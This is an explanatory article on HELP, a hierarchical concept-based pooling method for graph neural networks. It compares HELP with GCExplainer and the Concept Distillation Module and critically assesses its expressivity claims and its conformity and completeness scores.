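# HELP: Hierarchical Concept Explanations for Graph Neural Networks

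## What did earlier concept explanations of graph networks leave out?

HELP (Hierarchical Explainable Latent Pooling) is a design for a graph neural network (GNN), a neural network that takes a graph as input and updates each node's numbers using those of its neighbours. HELP merges groups of nodes step by step, so that a reader can see which small structures the network combines into larger ones. Jonas Jürß, Lucie Charlotte Magister, Pietro Barbiero, Pietro Liò and Nikola Simidjievski, all then at the University of Cambridge, introduced it in *Everybody Needs a Little HELP* (2023), a paper for the *New Frontiers in Graph Learning (GLFrontiers)* workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

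HELP responds to two earlier methods from much the same group of researchers: GCExplainer (2021), by Magister, Liò and two others, and the Concept Distillation Module (2022), with Magister and Barbiero as joint first authors.

### From a molecule to a prediction

Nitromethane's graph has seven nodes, one per atom, and one edge per bond. The carbon bonds to three hydrogens and a nitrogen, and the nitrogen bonds to two oxygens. Each node starts with a list of numbers that gives its element. The carbon starts as (0, 1, 0, 0), where the positions stand for hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen.

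A GNN layer then updates every node by message passing. For node $v$ the step from layer $\ell$ to layer $\ell+1$ is

$$\mathbf{x}_v^{\ell+1} = \phi_{\ell+1}\Big(\mathbf{x}_v^{\ell},\ \bigoplus_{u \in N(v)} \psi_{\ell+1}(\mathbf{x}_u^{\ell}, \mathbf{x}_v^{\ell})\Big)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours, $\psi$ computes a message from each of them, $\bigoplus$ combines the messages regardless of order, for instance by summing them, and $\phi$ combines the result with $v$'s own numbers. Training adjusts $\psi$ and $\phi$.

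The simplest version adds each neighbour's numbers to the node's own. After one layer the nitrogen holds (0, 1, 1, 2), which counts one carbon, the nitrogen itself and two oxygens. Each oxygen holds (0, 0, 1, 1). After two layers each oxygen holds (0, 1, 2, 3), which now includes the carbon two bonds away. The hydrogens affect the oxygens' numbers only from the third layer. In general, a node's numbers after $L$ layers, called its embedding, depend only on the nodes within $L$ edges of it, called its $L$-hop neighbourhood. The two oxygens hold identical numbers throughout because their surroundings are identical. Both earlier methods rely on nodes in similar surroundings getting similar embeddings.

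Many tasks need one prediction per graph, such as whether a molecule causes mutations. For these, the network pools all the final embeddings into a single vector, by summing or averaging, and a last function $g$ turns that vector into the prediction: $f(\mathcal{G}) = g(\text{GLOBALPOOL}(\text{GNN}(\mathcal{G})))$. The pooled vector doesn't show which atoms mattered.

### Concepts, and interpretability by design

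In this literature, a concept is a recurring structure that a person can recognise, such as the NO₂ group in a molecule or a star of replies around one user in an online discussion. In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues call a concept interpretable if a plain-language description, such as "nodes with exactly one neighbour", lets a practitioner predict which nodes belong to it in any graph. In a GNN for mutagenicity, they found single neurons (single entries of the embedding) that respond to NO₂ groups and others that respond to carbon rings. They also found that GNNs became harder to interpret the longer they trained, even after performance had levelled off.

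That finding complicates post-hoc explanation, which extracts an explanation from a finished network without changing it. Ordinary training rewards only correct predictions, so the explainer has to work with whatever the network has learned. The alternative is a network that is interpretable by design, whose structure is meant to show how it reaches a prediction.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the usual authority for preferring interpretable models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that explaining opaque models in fields like healthcare and criminal justice tends to perpetuate bad practice, and that designers should build interpretable models from the start. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she co-wrote, restates this as a burden of proof, arguing that nobody should use a black box for decisions that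 deeply affect lives without proving that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. Jürß and colleagues take as a premise her narrower point that post-hoc explanations tend to be less complete, less accurate and more prone to human error.

Barbiero shares the preference and has spent several years building models on it. The dblp page *Pietro Barbiero* lists HELP between *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) and *Relational Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), as part of a long series of work on networks that use concepts to make predictions. He made his definition of "interpretable" explicit only after HELP, in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025). There, a function is interpretable to a user when the function and the user reach the same result from the same input, given a translation between the function's variables and the user's words.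 Interpretability comes in degrees, since the results may match for only some inputs. Checking every input is impractical even for an image of 100 black-or-white pixels, which has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10³⁰. Concepts are appealing because they replace the pixels with a few variables that a person can survey.

By January 2026 he thought predictability was not enough. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model should keep only the information the task needs, that its concepts should mean what the user means by them, and that the user should be able to reason about its form. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability an artefact of model design. Its evidence is that interpretable versions of small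 language models closed most of the gap to an opaque model in predicting held-out text. The paper credits Rudin with the idea of interpretability as a constraint on the model, but rejects sparsity (using few features or parameters) as a universal requirement.

HELP fares worse by these later standards than it does in its own paper. GCExplainer, the Concept Distillation Module and HELP all find concepts without labels, and a person then looks at the groups and names them. Barbiero and colleagues criticise this arrangement in tools for language models, because each new version of a model may bring a different set of concepts that has to be named again. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects from the other side that preferring structure humans can interpret risks a streetlight effect, in which researchers overlook structure that affects the model's behaviour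 but fits no human category. The paper makes this objection to Barbiero's definition, but any search for nameable subgraphs in a GNN runs the same risk.

### GCExplainer

*GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) adapted a method for image networks to graphs. It explains a trained GNN without changing it.

1. Run the data through the network and record every node's embedding after the last message-passing layer.
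2. Group the embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into $k$ clusters so that each lies close to its cluster's centre. The user picks $k$. Each cluster counts as one concept.
3. For each cluster, take the five nodes nearest the centre and draw each with all its neighbours up to $n$ edges away. The user picks $n$ as well.
4. To explain a node, look up its cluster. To explain a whole graph, collect the clusters of all its nodes.

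The authors chose the last layer because later layers represent nodes better, which produces better clusters. Their main example is BA-Shapes, an artificial graph of 700 nodes in which 80 small "houses" are attached to a random base of 300 nodes. The network classifies each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as part of the base. The best setting they tried was $k = 10$ and $n = 2$. Different concepts fell into one cluster when $k = 5$, and the drawings included so many nodes from the random base when $n = 3$ that the house was hard to see.

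Magister and colleagues also noted that clustering at the pooling layers could produce concepts for units larger than nodes. This would require comparing structures across graphs, and they left it for future work.

### The Concept Distillation Module

A post-hoc method may describe a network correctly and still leave it as opaque as before. In *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks*, Magister, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) therefore moved the clustering inside the network, where training can shape it. They called this layer the Concept Encoder Module, then renamed it the Concept Distillation Module (CDM), the name used since, in the peer-reviewed version, *Concept Distillation in Graph Neural Networks*.

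The layer takes a node's final embedding, a list $\mathbf{h}_i$ of $m$ numbers, and applies a softmax, which turns the list into positive numbers that sum to 1. It then divides by the largest of them:

$$\tilde{q}_{iu} = \frac{\exp(h_{iu})}{\sum_{w=1}^{m}\exp(h_{iw})}, \qquad q_{iu} = \frac{\tilde{q}_{iu}}{\max_w \tilde{q}_{iw} + \epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Entries of at least 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0, which gives each node a binary code. Two nodes belong to the same concept exactly when their codes match.

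For the embedding (−1.2, 2.3), the softmax gives 0.03 and 0.97, dividing by the larger value gives 0.03 and 1, and the code is 01. For (2.2, 1.8), the softmax gives 0.60 and 0.40, the division gives 1 and 0.67, and the code is 11. (Magister and colleagues skip the division in their worked example and get 10 for this node.) Without the division, two entries could both reach 0.5 only in an exact tie, because softmax values sum to 1, and $m$ numbers would yield roughly $m$ codes instead of the $2^m$ that Magister and colleagues claim. The user sets $m$, which caps the number of concepts, and training determines how many of the codes occur. Magister and colleagues concede that this number is often large.

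A Logic Explained Network then makes the prediction from these values. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) presents this family of networks, which solve a task and explain the solution in first-order logic. An example of such a formula is that being human implies having hands and a head. In the CDM, the formula for a class consists of combinations of concepts joined by "or". The CDM uses a variant from *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021), whose first layer concentrates on the few most relevant concepts and so keeps the formulas short. On BA-Shapes, one rule is, in effect, that a node is in the middle of a house if it is a middle node on the near side of the edge that attaches the house, or a middle node on the far side.

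The network predicts from the concepts, so a person can change a prediction by correcting them. Suppose the network misclassifies a node with values (0.21, 0.93), which give it the code 01, and most nodes with that code sit in grids. An expert looks at the node's surroundings, sees a circle, and overwrites the values with (1, 1), the code of circle nodes. The Logic Explained Network then predicts again from the corrected values. In the authors' tests, fewer than ten such corrections raised accuracy by up to about 10% on two real datasets, one of molecules and one of Reddit threads. GCExplainer doesn't allow this kind of correction, because a new cluster label would not change the network it describes.

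### One layer, whole neighbourhoods

GCExplainer and the CDM both find concepts only after the last message-passing layer. Suppose a GNN first separates carbon rings from NO₂ groups and only later picks out rings that carry an NO₂ group. A user of either method would see the final category but not that the network had built it from two simpler ones. Xuanyuan and colleagues likewise built their class explanations from neurons after the final round of message passing. Jürß and colleagues call the result oversimplified, which is a fair complaint for anyone who wants to follow a computation from input to answer, because much of that computation happens in the early layers, which these methods leave unexplained.

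A separate problem is that the drawings can include atoms that aren't part of the concept. In nitromethane, the two-hop neighbourhood of an oxygen contains both oxygens, the nitrogen and the carbon. The carbon isn't part of the NO₂ group, but the drawing doesn't show this. At three hops, the drawing includes the entire molecule. Magister and colleagues name this as a main limitation of the CDM. They considered searching for the largest subgraph shared by all examples of a concept, but rejected the idea because it would take an extreme amount of computation even for small graphs.

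Their settings suggest a bigger problem than a few surplus nodes. On Tree-Cycles, a synthetic dataset of rings attached to a tree, the CDM's network has three layers, but the drawings extend to four hops, so the outermost nodes cannot have influenced the embedding being explained. On BA-Community, which joins two BA-Shapes graphs, the network has six layers but the drawings stop at two hops, so they omit nodes that may have mattered. The authors picked the radius to fit the structure they knew was in the data, which nobody could do for a dataset of unfamiliar molecules.

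The CDM has a further weakness when the task is to classify whole graphs. It averages the concept values of all nodes before the Logic Explained Network sees them:

$$\hat{y}^j = \text{LEN}\Big(\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n_j} \mathbf{q}_i^j\Big)$$

where $n_j$ is the number of nodes in graph $j$. Imagine that one entry is 1 for atoms in an NO₂ group and 0 for all others. Nitromethane then averages 3/7, or 0.43. Nitrobenzene, with 14 atoms and also exactly one such group, averages 0.21. Both values fall below the 0.5 threshold, although both molecules contain the group, and a molecule of 28 atoms with two groups would score 0.21 as well. The average mixes up whether a concept is present, how often it occurs and how large the graph is. Jürß and colleagues put the objection briefly: averaged values are no longer close to binary. The network can still predict from such fractions, and the CDM's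 accuracy held up against ordinary GNNs. What suffers is the explanation, because a logical formula over "present" and "absent" has little to say about 0.21.

HELP clusters nodes after every few layers and merges connected nodes that fall in the same cluster. Each merged piece shows which part of a neighbourhood belongs to the concept, and the next layers work on a smaller graph of these pieces. In a molecule, atoms would merge into functional groups, which chemists use to predict how a compound behaves, and later layers would process the groups and the links between them. In a social network, the pieces would be communities. Jürß and colleagues' central claim is that this reveals "how concepts from different GNN layers compose to new ones in later steps". Part of that is true by construction, since every later node consists of earlier ones. It depends on the trained networks whether a chemist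 would recognise the pieces at each level and whether the larger concepts draw their meaning from the smaller ones.

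## How does HELP build concepts layer by layer?

Jürß and colleagues use the term "pool block" for each round of GNN layers, clustering and merging. In their experiments, they used two blocks, each with two graph convolutional network (GCN) layers, a standard type of GNN layer.

### Inside a pool block

HELP works on batches of graphs, usually 64 at a time. A pool block has five steps:

1. Run the block's GNN layers on each graph separately.
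2. Put the embeddings of all nodes from all graphs in the batch together and run k-means, the clustering algorithm that GCExplainer also uses. The user sets the number of clusters $k$ for each block. Each cluster is a concept.
3. Within each graph, look only at edges whose two ends lie in the same cluster. Any group of nodes that these edges link together, called a connected component, becomes one new node.
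4. Give the new node the average of its members' embeddings. For a component $C$, this is $\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{v \in C} \mathbf{x}_v$.
5. Draw an edge between two new nodes if any edge ran between their members.

After the last block, HELP applies a few more GNN layers, sums over all remaining nodes, and feeds the sum to a small neural network that outputs a prediction.

In a chain of six nodes, the embeddings after the GNN layers might be the single numbers 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.1. With $k = 2$, k-means puts the four low values in one cluster and the two high values in the other. Neighbouring nodes in the same cluster merge, so the first two, the middle two and the last two each become one node. The result is a chain of three nodes with embeddings 0.15, 0.95 and 0.15, in which the "low" concept occurs twice.

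Merging by cluster alone would have left two nodes, and the later layers would have had no information that low pieces lie on both sides of the high one. HELP therefore merges only connected nodes. A molecule with NO₂ groups at opposite ends, for example, should keep a separate node for each group.

Merging also lets information cross the graph in fewer GNN layers. Information needs five layers to travel from one end of the original chain to the other, but only two on the pooled chain. Stacking more layers instead is known to cause oversmoothing, in which the embeddings of all nodes become increasingly similar.

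A block doesn't always shrink the graph. If the pooled chain were alone in its batch and the second block also had $k = 2$, the two end nodes would share a cluster and the middle node would have its own. No neighbours would share a cluster, so nothing would merge.

The number of clusters therefore limits how many kinds of piece a graph can have, but not how many pieces. The chain ended up with more nodes than clusters because one concept occurred in two places. A connected graph whose nodes all fall in one cluster shrinks to a single node, even with $k = 20$. Jürß and colleagues recommend setting $k$ slightly too high, since the network can usually split a concept into finer ones without harming the prediction. The split can still change what a reader sees, because a ring no longer becomes one node if its neighbouring atoms fall into two concepts.

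### How DiffPool and ASAP differ

Jürß and colleagues compare HELP with two pooling methods that give the user more direct control over the size of the pooled graph. DiffPool (2018) learns a table of weights $S$, in which each row divides one old node among $K$ new ones. The new embeddings are $S^\top X$ and the new connections are $S^\top A S$, where $X$ holds the old embeddings and $A$ the old connections. Every pooled graph has $K$ nodes, nearly all connected to each other.

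Castellana and Bianchi (2025) point out in *BN-Pool* that users typically set $K$ to a fraction of the average graph size, which enlarges graphs with fewer than $K$ nodes. If the average molecule has 30 atoms and $K$ is half of that, nitromethane's seven atoms become 15 nodes.

According to *The expressive power of pooling in Graph Neural Networks* (Bianchi and Lachi, 2023), ASAP (2020) forms a candidate cluster around every node. It weights each cluster's members with a learned attention mechanism, scores the clusters, and keeps a fixed fraction with the highest scores. If that fraction is one half, a six-node chain always becomes three nodes, whereas HELP could turn it into anything from one node to six, depending on the embeddings.

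Jürß and colleagues call HELP the first method that can learn to divide graphs into a variable number of arbitrary connected pieces without spectral methods, which rely on computationally intensive matrix decompositions. HELP adapted the number of new nodes to each graph before BN-Pool, which Castellana and Bianchi later described as the first clustering-based method to do so. Their narrower claim about soft clustering, where a node can belong partly to several clusters, doesn't conflict with HELP, which assigns each node to exactly one.

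GDPool, the method in *Graph-Dependent Pooling* (Yoon and Jang, 2026), does not preset the number of clusters. A node becomes the centre of a cluster when it receives more than average attention from the other nodes. In Yoon and Jang's tests, GDPool had lower error than nine other pooling methods on all five prediction targets. But it has a real drawback for HELP's purpose, because every node contributes to every cluster, wherever it sits in the graph, so a new node does not correspond to one connected piece that a chemist could circle on a drawing.

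### When a batch lacks a concept

K-means returns $k$ clusters whether or not the batch contains $k$ concepts. Suppose a network has learned three concepts with embeddings near 0.15, 0.95 and 2, and a batch contains the six-node chain but nothing near 2. With $k = 3$, the best split separates the embeddings at 0.1 from those at 0.2, so the chain becomes five nodes instead of three. The later layers would receive the same structure sometimes as one node and sometimes as two, which makes it hard for them to learn anything stable from it.

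Jürß and colleagues fix this by merging clusters whose centres are close together. They set the threshold as a percentage of the largest distance between any two centres, because the scale of the embeddings changes during training. In the example, the centres are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.95, so the largest distance is 0.85 and a 20% threshold is 0.17. The two low clusters are only 0.1 apart, so they merge, and the chain has three nodes again. If cluster A is within the threshold of B, and B is within the threshold of C, all three merge, even if A and C are farther apart than the threshold.

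When there are only two clusters, the relative threshold never merges them, even in a batch that contains only one concept, because their distance is always 100% of the largest distance. A rare cluster far from the rest could also cause distinct concepts to merge, because it increases the largest distance and therefore the threshold.

Jürß and colleagues also tried global clustering, which avoids the problem. It stores the embeddings from a whole epoch (one pass through the training data), clusters them together, and keeps the centres fixed for the next epoch. However, the model's behaviour changes suddenly whenever the centres change. The method also needs enough memory to hold every embedding at once, which ruled it out for their largest dataset, REDDIT-BINARY.

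In the batch-wise version of HELP, as published, a molecule's prediction can depend on the other molecules in its batch, because they influence the clusters.

### What the gradients miss

Neural networks learn using gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would change the error. Assigning a node to a cluster is all or nothing, but gradients still pass through the merged nodes because each new embedding is an average of old ones. In the chain, raising the second node from 0.2 to 0.22 raises the first merged node from 0.15 to 0.16.

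This gradient cannot measure the effect of moving a node to another cluster. Suppose the two centres are fixed at 0.15 and 0.95, so the boundary lies at 0.55. With the second node at 0.54, the first two merged nodes have embeddings 0.32 and 0.95. At 0.56, the second node joins the high piece instead, and the embeddings jump to 0.10 and 0.82. The gradient just below the boundary does not reflect this jump. Training can therefore improve the embeddings under the current grouping, but it gets no direct signal that a different grouping would be better.

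Jürß and colleagues expected HELP to work anyway, because GCExplainer had found meaningful clusters in ordinary GNNs that nobody had trained to form them. They also built a version that does estimate the effect of regrouping. It treats everything from a clustering step up to the final sum as one function $f$ of the node embeddings $\mathbf{x}$, adds random noise $\varepsilon_i$ to the embeddings several times, and runs the network on each copy. It then finds the flattest hyperplane through the results, meaning the smallest matrix $A$ for which

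$$A^\top \begin{pmatrix} \mathbf{x} + \varepsilon_i \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = f(\mathbf{x} + \varepsilon_i) \quad \text{for every } i,$$

and uses its slope as a gradient. The noise has to be large enough for some copies to land on the other side of a cluster boundary. To steady the training, the method averages this estimate with the exact gradient.

The idea worked well on a toy function of two variables. The search started on a flat plateau, where the exact gradient is zero, so ordinary training would never move. With 20 noisy points per step, the search left the plateau and ended up far down the slope on the other side.

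In HELP itself, neither alternative made a clear difference. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of test accuracy, in percent, over three trained models. Synthetic Hierarchical consists of artificial graphs built from small shapes arranged into larger ones. In BBBP, the task is to predict whether a molecule can cross the blood-brain barrier.

| Dataset | Standard HELP | Global clustering | Hyperplane gradients |
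|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Hierarchical | 99.9 ± 0.2 | 99.6 ± 0.7 | 97.9 ± 2.7 |
| Mutagenicity | 77.0 ± 2.3 | 78.7 ± 2.0 | 78.0 ± 0.9 |
| BBBP | 85.0 ± 1.6 | 86.2 ± 2.2 | 84.6 ± 3.4 |

All the differences from standard HELP are within one standard deviation, using the larger of the two standard deviations. The hyperplane version used ten samples and took about 9.5 times as long per epoch, so the authors kept the simple version.

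The result seems too weak to confirm, as the authors claim, that useful clusters form without explicit training. Three models per setting could easily miss a difference of a point or two, and the authors say that the computation required prevented a thorough search for good settings. Ten samples can also reveal the slope in only a handful of directions, while a batch of 64 graphs with 32 numbers per node has at least 2,048 coordinates, and usually many times more. The experiment shows that this estimate didn't help much, but a better one might.

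Other pooling methods guide the grouping with extra training objectives at each level. DiffPool, for example, rewards groupings that reflect the graph's edges. Yoon and Jang found that such objectives do little to reinforce each other across levels. In DiffPool and three other methods, the alignment between gradients from different levels stayed below 0.1 throughout training, where 1 means the same direction and negative values mean conflict. HELP avoids this problem by training only on the prediction error, but its objective doesn't directly reward good groupings.

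### Which graphs can HELP tell apart?

Jürß and colleagues make a second claim for HELP, that it can distinguish graphs that ordinary GNNs cannot. The usual yardstick is the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test, or 1-WL. It gives each node a colour according to its features and then recolours all nodes in rounds:

$$c_v^{(t)} = \text{HASH}\big(c_v^{(t-1)}, \{\!\{c_u^{(t-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\!\}\big)$$

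The double braces mark a collection that can contain repeats, and HASH gives each distinct combination its own new colour. The test stops when a round produces no new colours. If two graphs have different numbers of nodes of any colour in any round, they are different graphs. If these counts always match, the test cannot tell the graphs apart, though they may still be different.

A message-passing layer does much the same with numbers instead of colours, so no ordinary GNN can separate graphs that 1-WL cannot. Stronger versions of the test colour groups of $k$ nodes at once, but *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes that networks built to match them need computation that grows as $n^k$ for $n$ nodes, which limits them to small graphs.

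The standard example of a failure compares two separate triangles with a single hexagon, with identical features on all nodes. Both graphs have six nodes, and every node has two neighbours of the same colour, so recolouring never distinguishes the graphs. An ordinary GNN gives every node the same embedding $\mathbf{h}$, and summing the embeddings gives $6\mathbf{h}$ for both graphs.

HELP puts all the nodes in one cluster and merges connected ones. The triangles become two nodes and the hexagon becomes one, each with embedding $\mathbf{h}$. If the later layers keep the embedding nonzero, the final sum for the triangles is twice that for the hexagon, and the classifier can tell them apart.

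Jürß and colleagues tested whether HELP can pass the 1-WL limit on graphs of 6 to 40 nodes that consist of either one circle or two. HELP classified all of them correctly. ASAP reached 93.9% accuracy, which suggests that it can also pass the limit, although the researchers knew of no earlier mention of this. GCN and DiffPool reached 53.5%, the same as always guessing the more common class. The task suits HELP unusually well because the answer is the number of connected components, and HELP's merging step finds exactly those components. The test shows that HELP can pass the 1-WL limit, but provides little evidence of how often that matters in real data.

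The paper goes further and calls HELP "strictly more expressive" than standard GNNs, arguing that it can also separate everything its own GNN layers could separate. A triangle and a hexagon, again with identical node features, are a counterexample. Every node in both graphs has the embedding $\mathbf{h}$, and HELP reduces each graph to a single node with that embedding, so its predictions for the two must be the same. A GNN that sums the embeddings gets $3\mathbf{h}$ and $6\mathbf{h}$. The claim would hold if HELP could always leave every node unmerged, but k-means cannot separate identical points, whatever the network's weights. Cyclopropane and cyclohexane produce these two graphs in any dataset that omits hydrogens and records only the element of each atom.

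The cause is the averaging, which discards the size of each piece. Bianchi and Lachi prove that pooling preserves what the preceding layers could distinguish if three conditions hold:

- The sums of the node embeddings differ between the two graphs before pooling.
- Each old node contributes the same total weight to the new nodes.
- Each new embedding is the weighted sum of the old ones.

HELP meets the second condition, since each node goes to exactly one new node, but it breaks the third. DiffPool meets both conditions. ASAP breaks the second because it drops nodes, and the third because it multiplies the embedding of each node it keeps by that node's score. Breaking a condition doesn't prove a loss, because the conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, but the triangle and hexagon example does prove one.

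If HELP summed instead of averaging, the triangle would become $3\mathbf{h}$ and the hexagon $6\mathbf{h}$. Two triangles would still differ from a hexagon as long as the later layers did more than rescale their input. If they only rescaled it, the totals would match, since $3\mathbf{h} + 3\mathbf{h} = 6\mathbf{h}$. But summing would also separate long and short carbon chains, which Jürß and colleagues want to share a concept when length doesn't matter to the prediction. Averaging distinguishes fewer graphs but gives concepts that ignore size, a trade-off the paper doesn't discuss.

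*Graph Pooling Provably Improves Expressivity* (Lachi, Moallemy-Oureh and colleagues, 2023), presented at the same workshop as HELP, uses the same triangles and hexagon to prove when pooling adds expressive power. Pooling can do this by grouping nodes according to a structural property that 1-WL cannot detect, such as which nodes lie on the same cycle, or by replacing duplicate edges between new nodes with a single edge. If the corners of each triangle are coloured A, B and C, and those of the hexagon A, B, C, A, B, C, then merging each connected A and B turns the triangles into two separate pairs of nodes and the hexagon into a ring of four, which 1-WL can tell apart.

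HELP can use both routes, since it merges connected pieces and keeps at most one edge between any two of them. The proofs, however, require that grouping and combining together always give different results for different collections of embeddings, which averaging does not guarantee. HELP and a GNN with sum pooling can each separate some graphs that the other cannot.

Later work has kept the same division. Lachi, Moallemy-Oureh and colleagues (2025), in *Expressive Pooling for Graph Neural Networks*, sorted eight common pooling methods by their two routes, and those that qualified separated more graphs in tests. Sbicego, Dong and Thanou (2026), in *Hierarchical Graph Representation Learning with Pooling-Induced Substructures*, state that pooling that groups nodes only by their learned embeddings cannot be more expressive than the GNN beneath it, while pooling based on the graph's structure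 can. HELP falls between the two because it clusters nodes by their embeddings and merges them using edges, and all of its extra expressive power comes from the merging.

Sbicego and colleagues also tested whether pooling helps when the answer depends on large-scale structure. In one artificial dataset, communities of nodes form either a ring or a two-sided pattern. ASAP was among the best learned pooling methods on this dataset, while DiffPool did no better than a plain GNN. In another, the communities are either equal or unequal in size, and none of the learned pooling methods they tried beat the plain GNN. They did not test HELP, but the second dataset would be hard for it because averaging discards the sizes of the merged pieces.

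Their own method keeps each cluster as a small graph and runs GNN layers inside it before collapsing it. Its average rank across real datasets was 1.36, better than the 2.31 of a matched version that collapses clusters immediately. Compared with a plain GNN, it did better on data with nested communities, such as Reddit threads, but slightly worse on average on two sets of molecules. When they fitted a statistical model of nested communities to those molecules, nearly every molecule came out as one undivided group. That model uses only the pattern of bonds, not the elements, so it could easily miss an NO₂ group. Even so, hierarchical pooling has a weaker record on molecules, which make up two of HELP's three real datasets, than on social networks.

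## Are HELP's concepts cleaner than those of earlier methods?

Jürß and colleagues claim that HELP's concepts are "significantly easier to fully understand" than those of earlier methods. Their evidence is mainly two scores. Conformity, which they introduced, measures how free a concept is of rare structures, and completeness measures how well the concepts predict the label.

### From purity to conformity

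GCExplainer came with a score called purity, based on the graph edit distance. This is the lowest total cost of the edits, such as adding or deleting a node or an edge, that turn one graph into another:

$$d(G, H) = \min_{S}\ \sum_{e \in S} \text{cost}(e)$$

Here $S$ runs over every sequence of edits that turns graph $G$ into graph $H$. Magister and colleagues applied this measure to the neighbourhoods of nodes in the same cluster. A purity of 0 means the neighbourhoods are identical, and higher values are worse. On Mutagenicity, concepts had an average purity of 7.0, and the worst had 14.5.

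Purity scores, where lower is better, didn't always match what a reader would see. On BA-Shapes with two-hop neighbourhoods, five clusters averaged 1.0 and ten averaged 3.4, even though the five clusters had grouped different concepts together. Fifteen clusters with three-hop neighbourhoods got a perfect 0. Some of these scores may be too favourable because of missing data. According to Jürß and colleagues, the GCExplainer team ignored graphs above a certain size because the edit distance takes so long to compute.

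Jürß and colleagues have three objections to purity:

- Edit distance is a poor guide to meaning. One edit can separate two functional groups with very different effects, while two neighbourhoods that show the same concept may differ in many irrelevant nodes.
- Purity ignores node features. Without the elements, an NO₂ group and a chain of three carbons are both three nodes in a row, at distance 0.
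- Purity expects one structure per concept, so it penalises a concept that takes in carbon chains of different lengths.

A cost for changing an atom's element would deal with the missing features. The other two objections are harder to patch.

Conformity replaces distances with counts. At level 1, after the first pool block, two merged pieces are of the same type if they have the same shape with the same elements in the same places. At later levels, concept labels take the place of elements. If concept $c$ contains $o_c$ pieces, of which $o_c^{(j)}$ are of type $j$, then

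$$\text{conf}(c) = \frac{1}{o_c}\sum_{j} o_c^{(j)}\,\mathbb{1}\big[o_c^{(j)} \ge t\,o_c\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when type $j$ makes up at least a fraction $t$ of the concept, and 0 otherwise. Jürß and colleagues set $t$ to 10%. Suppose a concept contains 100 pieces of four types, numbering 60, 25, 9 and 6. The first two types pass the threshold and the others count as noise, so the concept scores 85%.

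The threshold can change the score abruptly. A concept with ten equally common types scores 100%, because each makes up exactly a tenth, but one with eleven scores 0%, because each makes up only 9.1%. A reader would hardly notice the difference between them. Any concept with ten or fewer pieces scores 100%, whatever those pieces are. These tiny concepts count as much as huge ones, because a layer's score is a plain average over its non-empty concepts.

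Conformity also doesn't measure partial similarity. Under this metric, an NO₂ group with one extra carbon differs from a plain NO₂ group as much as a benzene ring does. When Jürß and colleagues drew the concepts for the two molecule datasets, many rare types were slight variants of common ones, so they merged the rare types into the common ones to keep the drawings readable. The scores do not include this merging, and some of the differences they count as noise would seem minor to a chemist.

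### Completeness and its baseline

Researchers measure completeness by training a decision tree, a simple classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests, to predict the label from the concepts alone. The completeness score is the tree's accuracy on test data. For whole graphs, GCExplainer's version predicted the label from one node's concept at a time and averaged the accuracy over the nodes. This works badly if, for example, a molecule's class depends on its having both a ring and an NO₂ group, because no single atom's concept can determine the class. Jürß and colleagues instead give the tree the multiset of the graph's concepts, which records how often each one occurs.

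The tree learns from the true labels, so completeness measures the information in the concepts, whether or not the network uses it. On BBBP, GCExplainer's concepts predicted the label with 86.0% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the network they came from.

Jürß and colleagues also introduced a useful baseline, feature completeness, for which the tree receives only the nodes' input features. For their molecules, it receives the atoms' elements but no information about the bonds. A concept that adds nothing to this baseline may still be a recognisable structure, but it doesn't help predict the label.

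Neither conformity nor completeness means much alone. A scheme that made each element a concept and merged nothing would have a conformity of 100%, since every carbon is the same type of piece as every other carbon. Completeness can also be high when the concepts don't correspond to clear subgraphs. In *Subgraph Concept Networks*, Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues (2026) combined a concept-based network with DiffPool and tested it on random graphs, half of which had a small grid attached. The concepts reached a completeness of 83.8%, but in the graphs the researchers inspected, nearly all nodes were in one cluster and no clear subgraphs emerged.

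### The level 1 scores

All the networks in the HELP paper used the same GCN layers. HELP has six, two in each pool block and two after the last block. The plain GCN has the same six layers without the pooling, and GCExplainer clusters the embeddings from the plain GCN's final layer. DiffPool and ASAP normally use more elaborate layers, which Jürß and colleagues replaced with GCN layers. They trained three models per setting with different random seeds, using 80% of the data for training and 10% each for validation and testing.

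On Synthetic Hierarchical, the network has to identify both the small shapes in a graph and the larger shape they form. Mutagenicity and BBBP are the two sets of molecules. REDDIT-BINARY contains Reddit threads, with users as nodes and replies as edges. The network has to distinguish discussions from question-and-answer sessions.

The table gives means and standard deviations in percent. HELP's scores are for level 1.

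| Dataset | Conformity: HELP | Conformity: GCExplainer | Completeness: HELP | Completeness: GCExplainer | Completeness: features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Hierarchical | 99.8 ± 0.4 | 16.8 ± 1.8 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 46.9 ± 0.0 |
| Mutagenicity | 83.6 ± 0.3 | 16.5 ± 10.1 | 73.7 ± 2.7 | 77.5 ± 2.4 | 62.1 ± 0.7 |
| BBBP | 84.8 ± 1.4 | 5.8 ± 6.0 | 80.8 ± 1.4 | 86.0 ± 1.6 | 79.4 ± 0.9 |

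HELP scores far higher than GCExplainer on conformity. On completeness, it ties on the artificial graphs and does worse on both molecular datasets. The paper's results section nevertheless opens with the claim that HELP outperforms GCExplainer on both scores. A few paragraphs later, it describes GCExplainer's completeness as "slightly higher", which understates the 5.2-point gap on BBBP.

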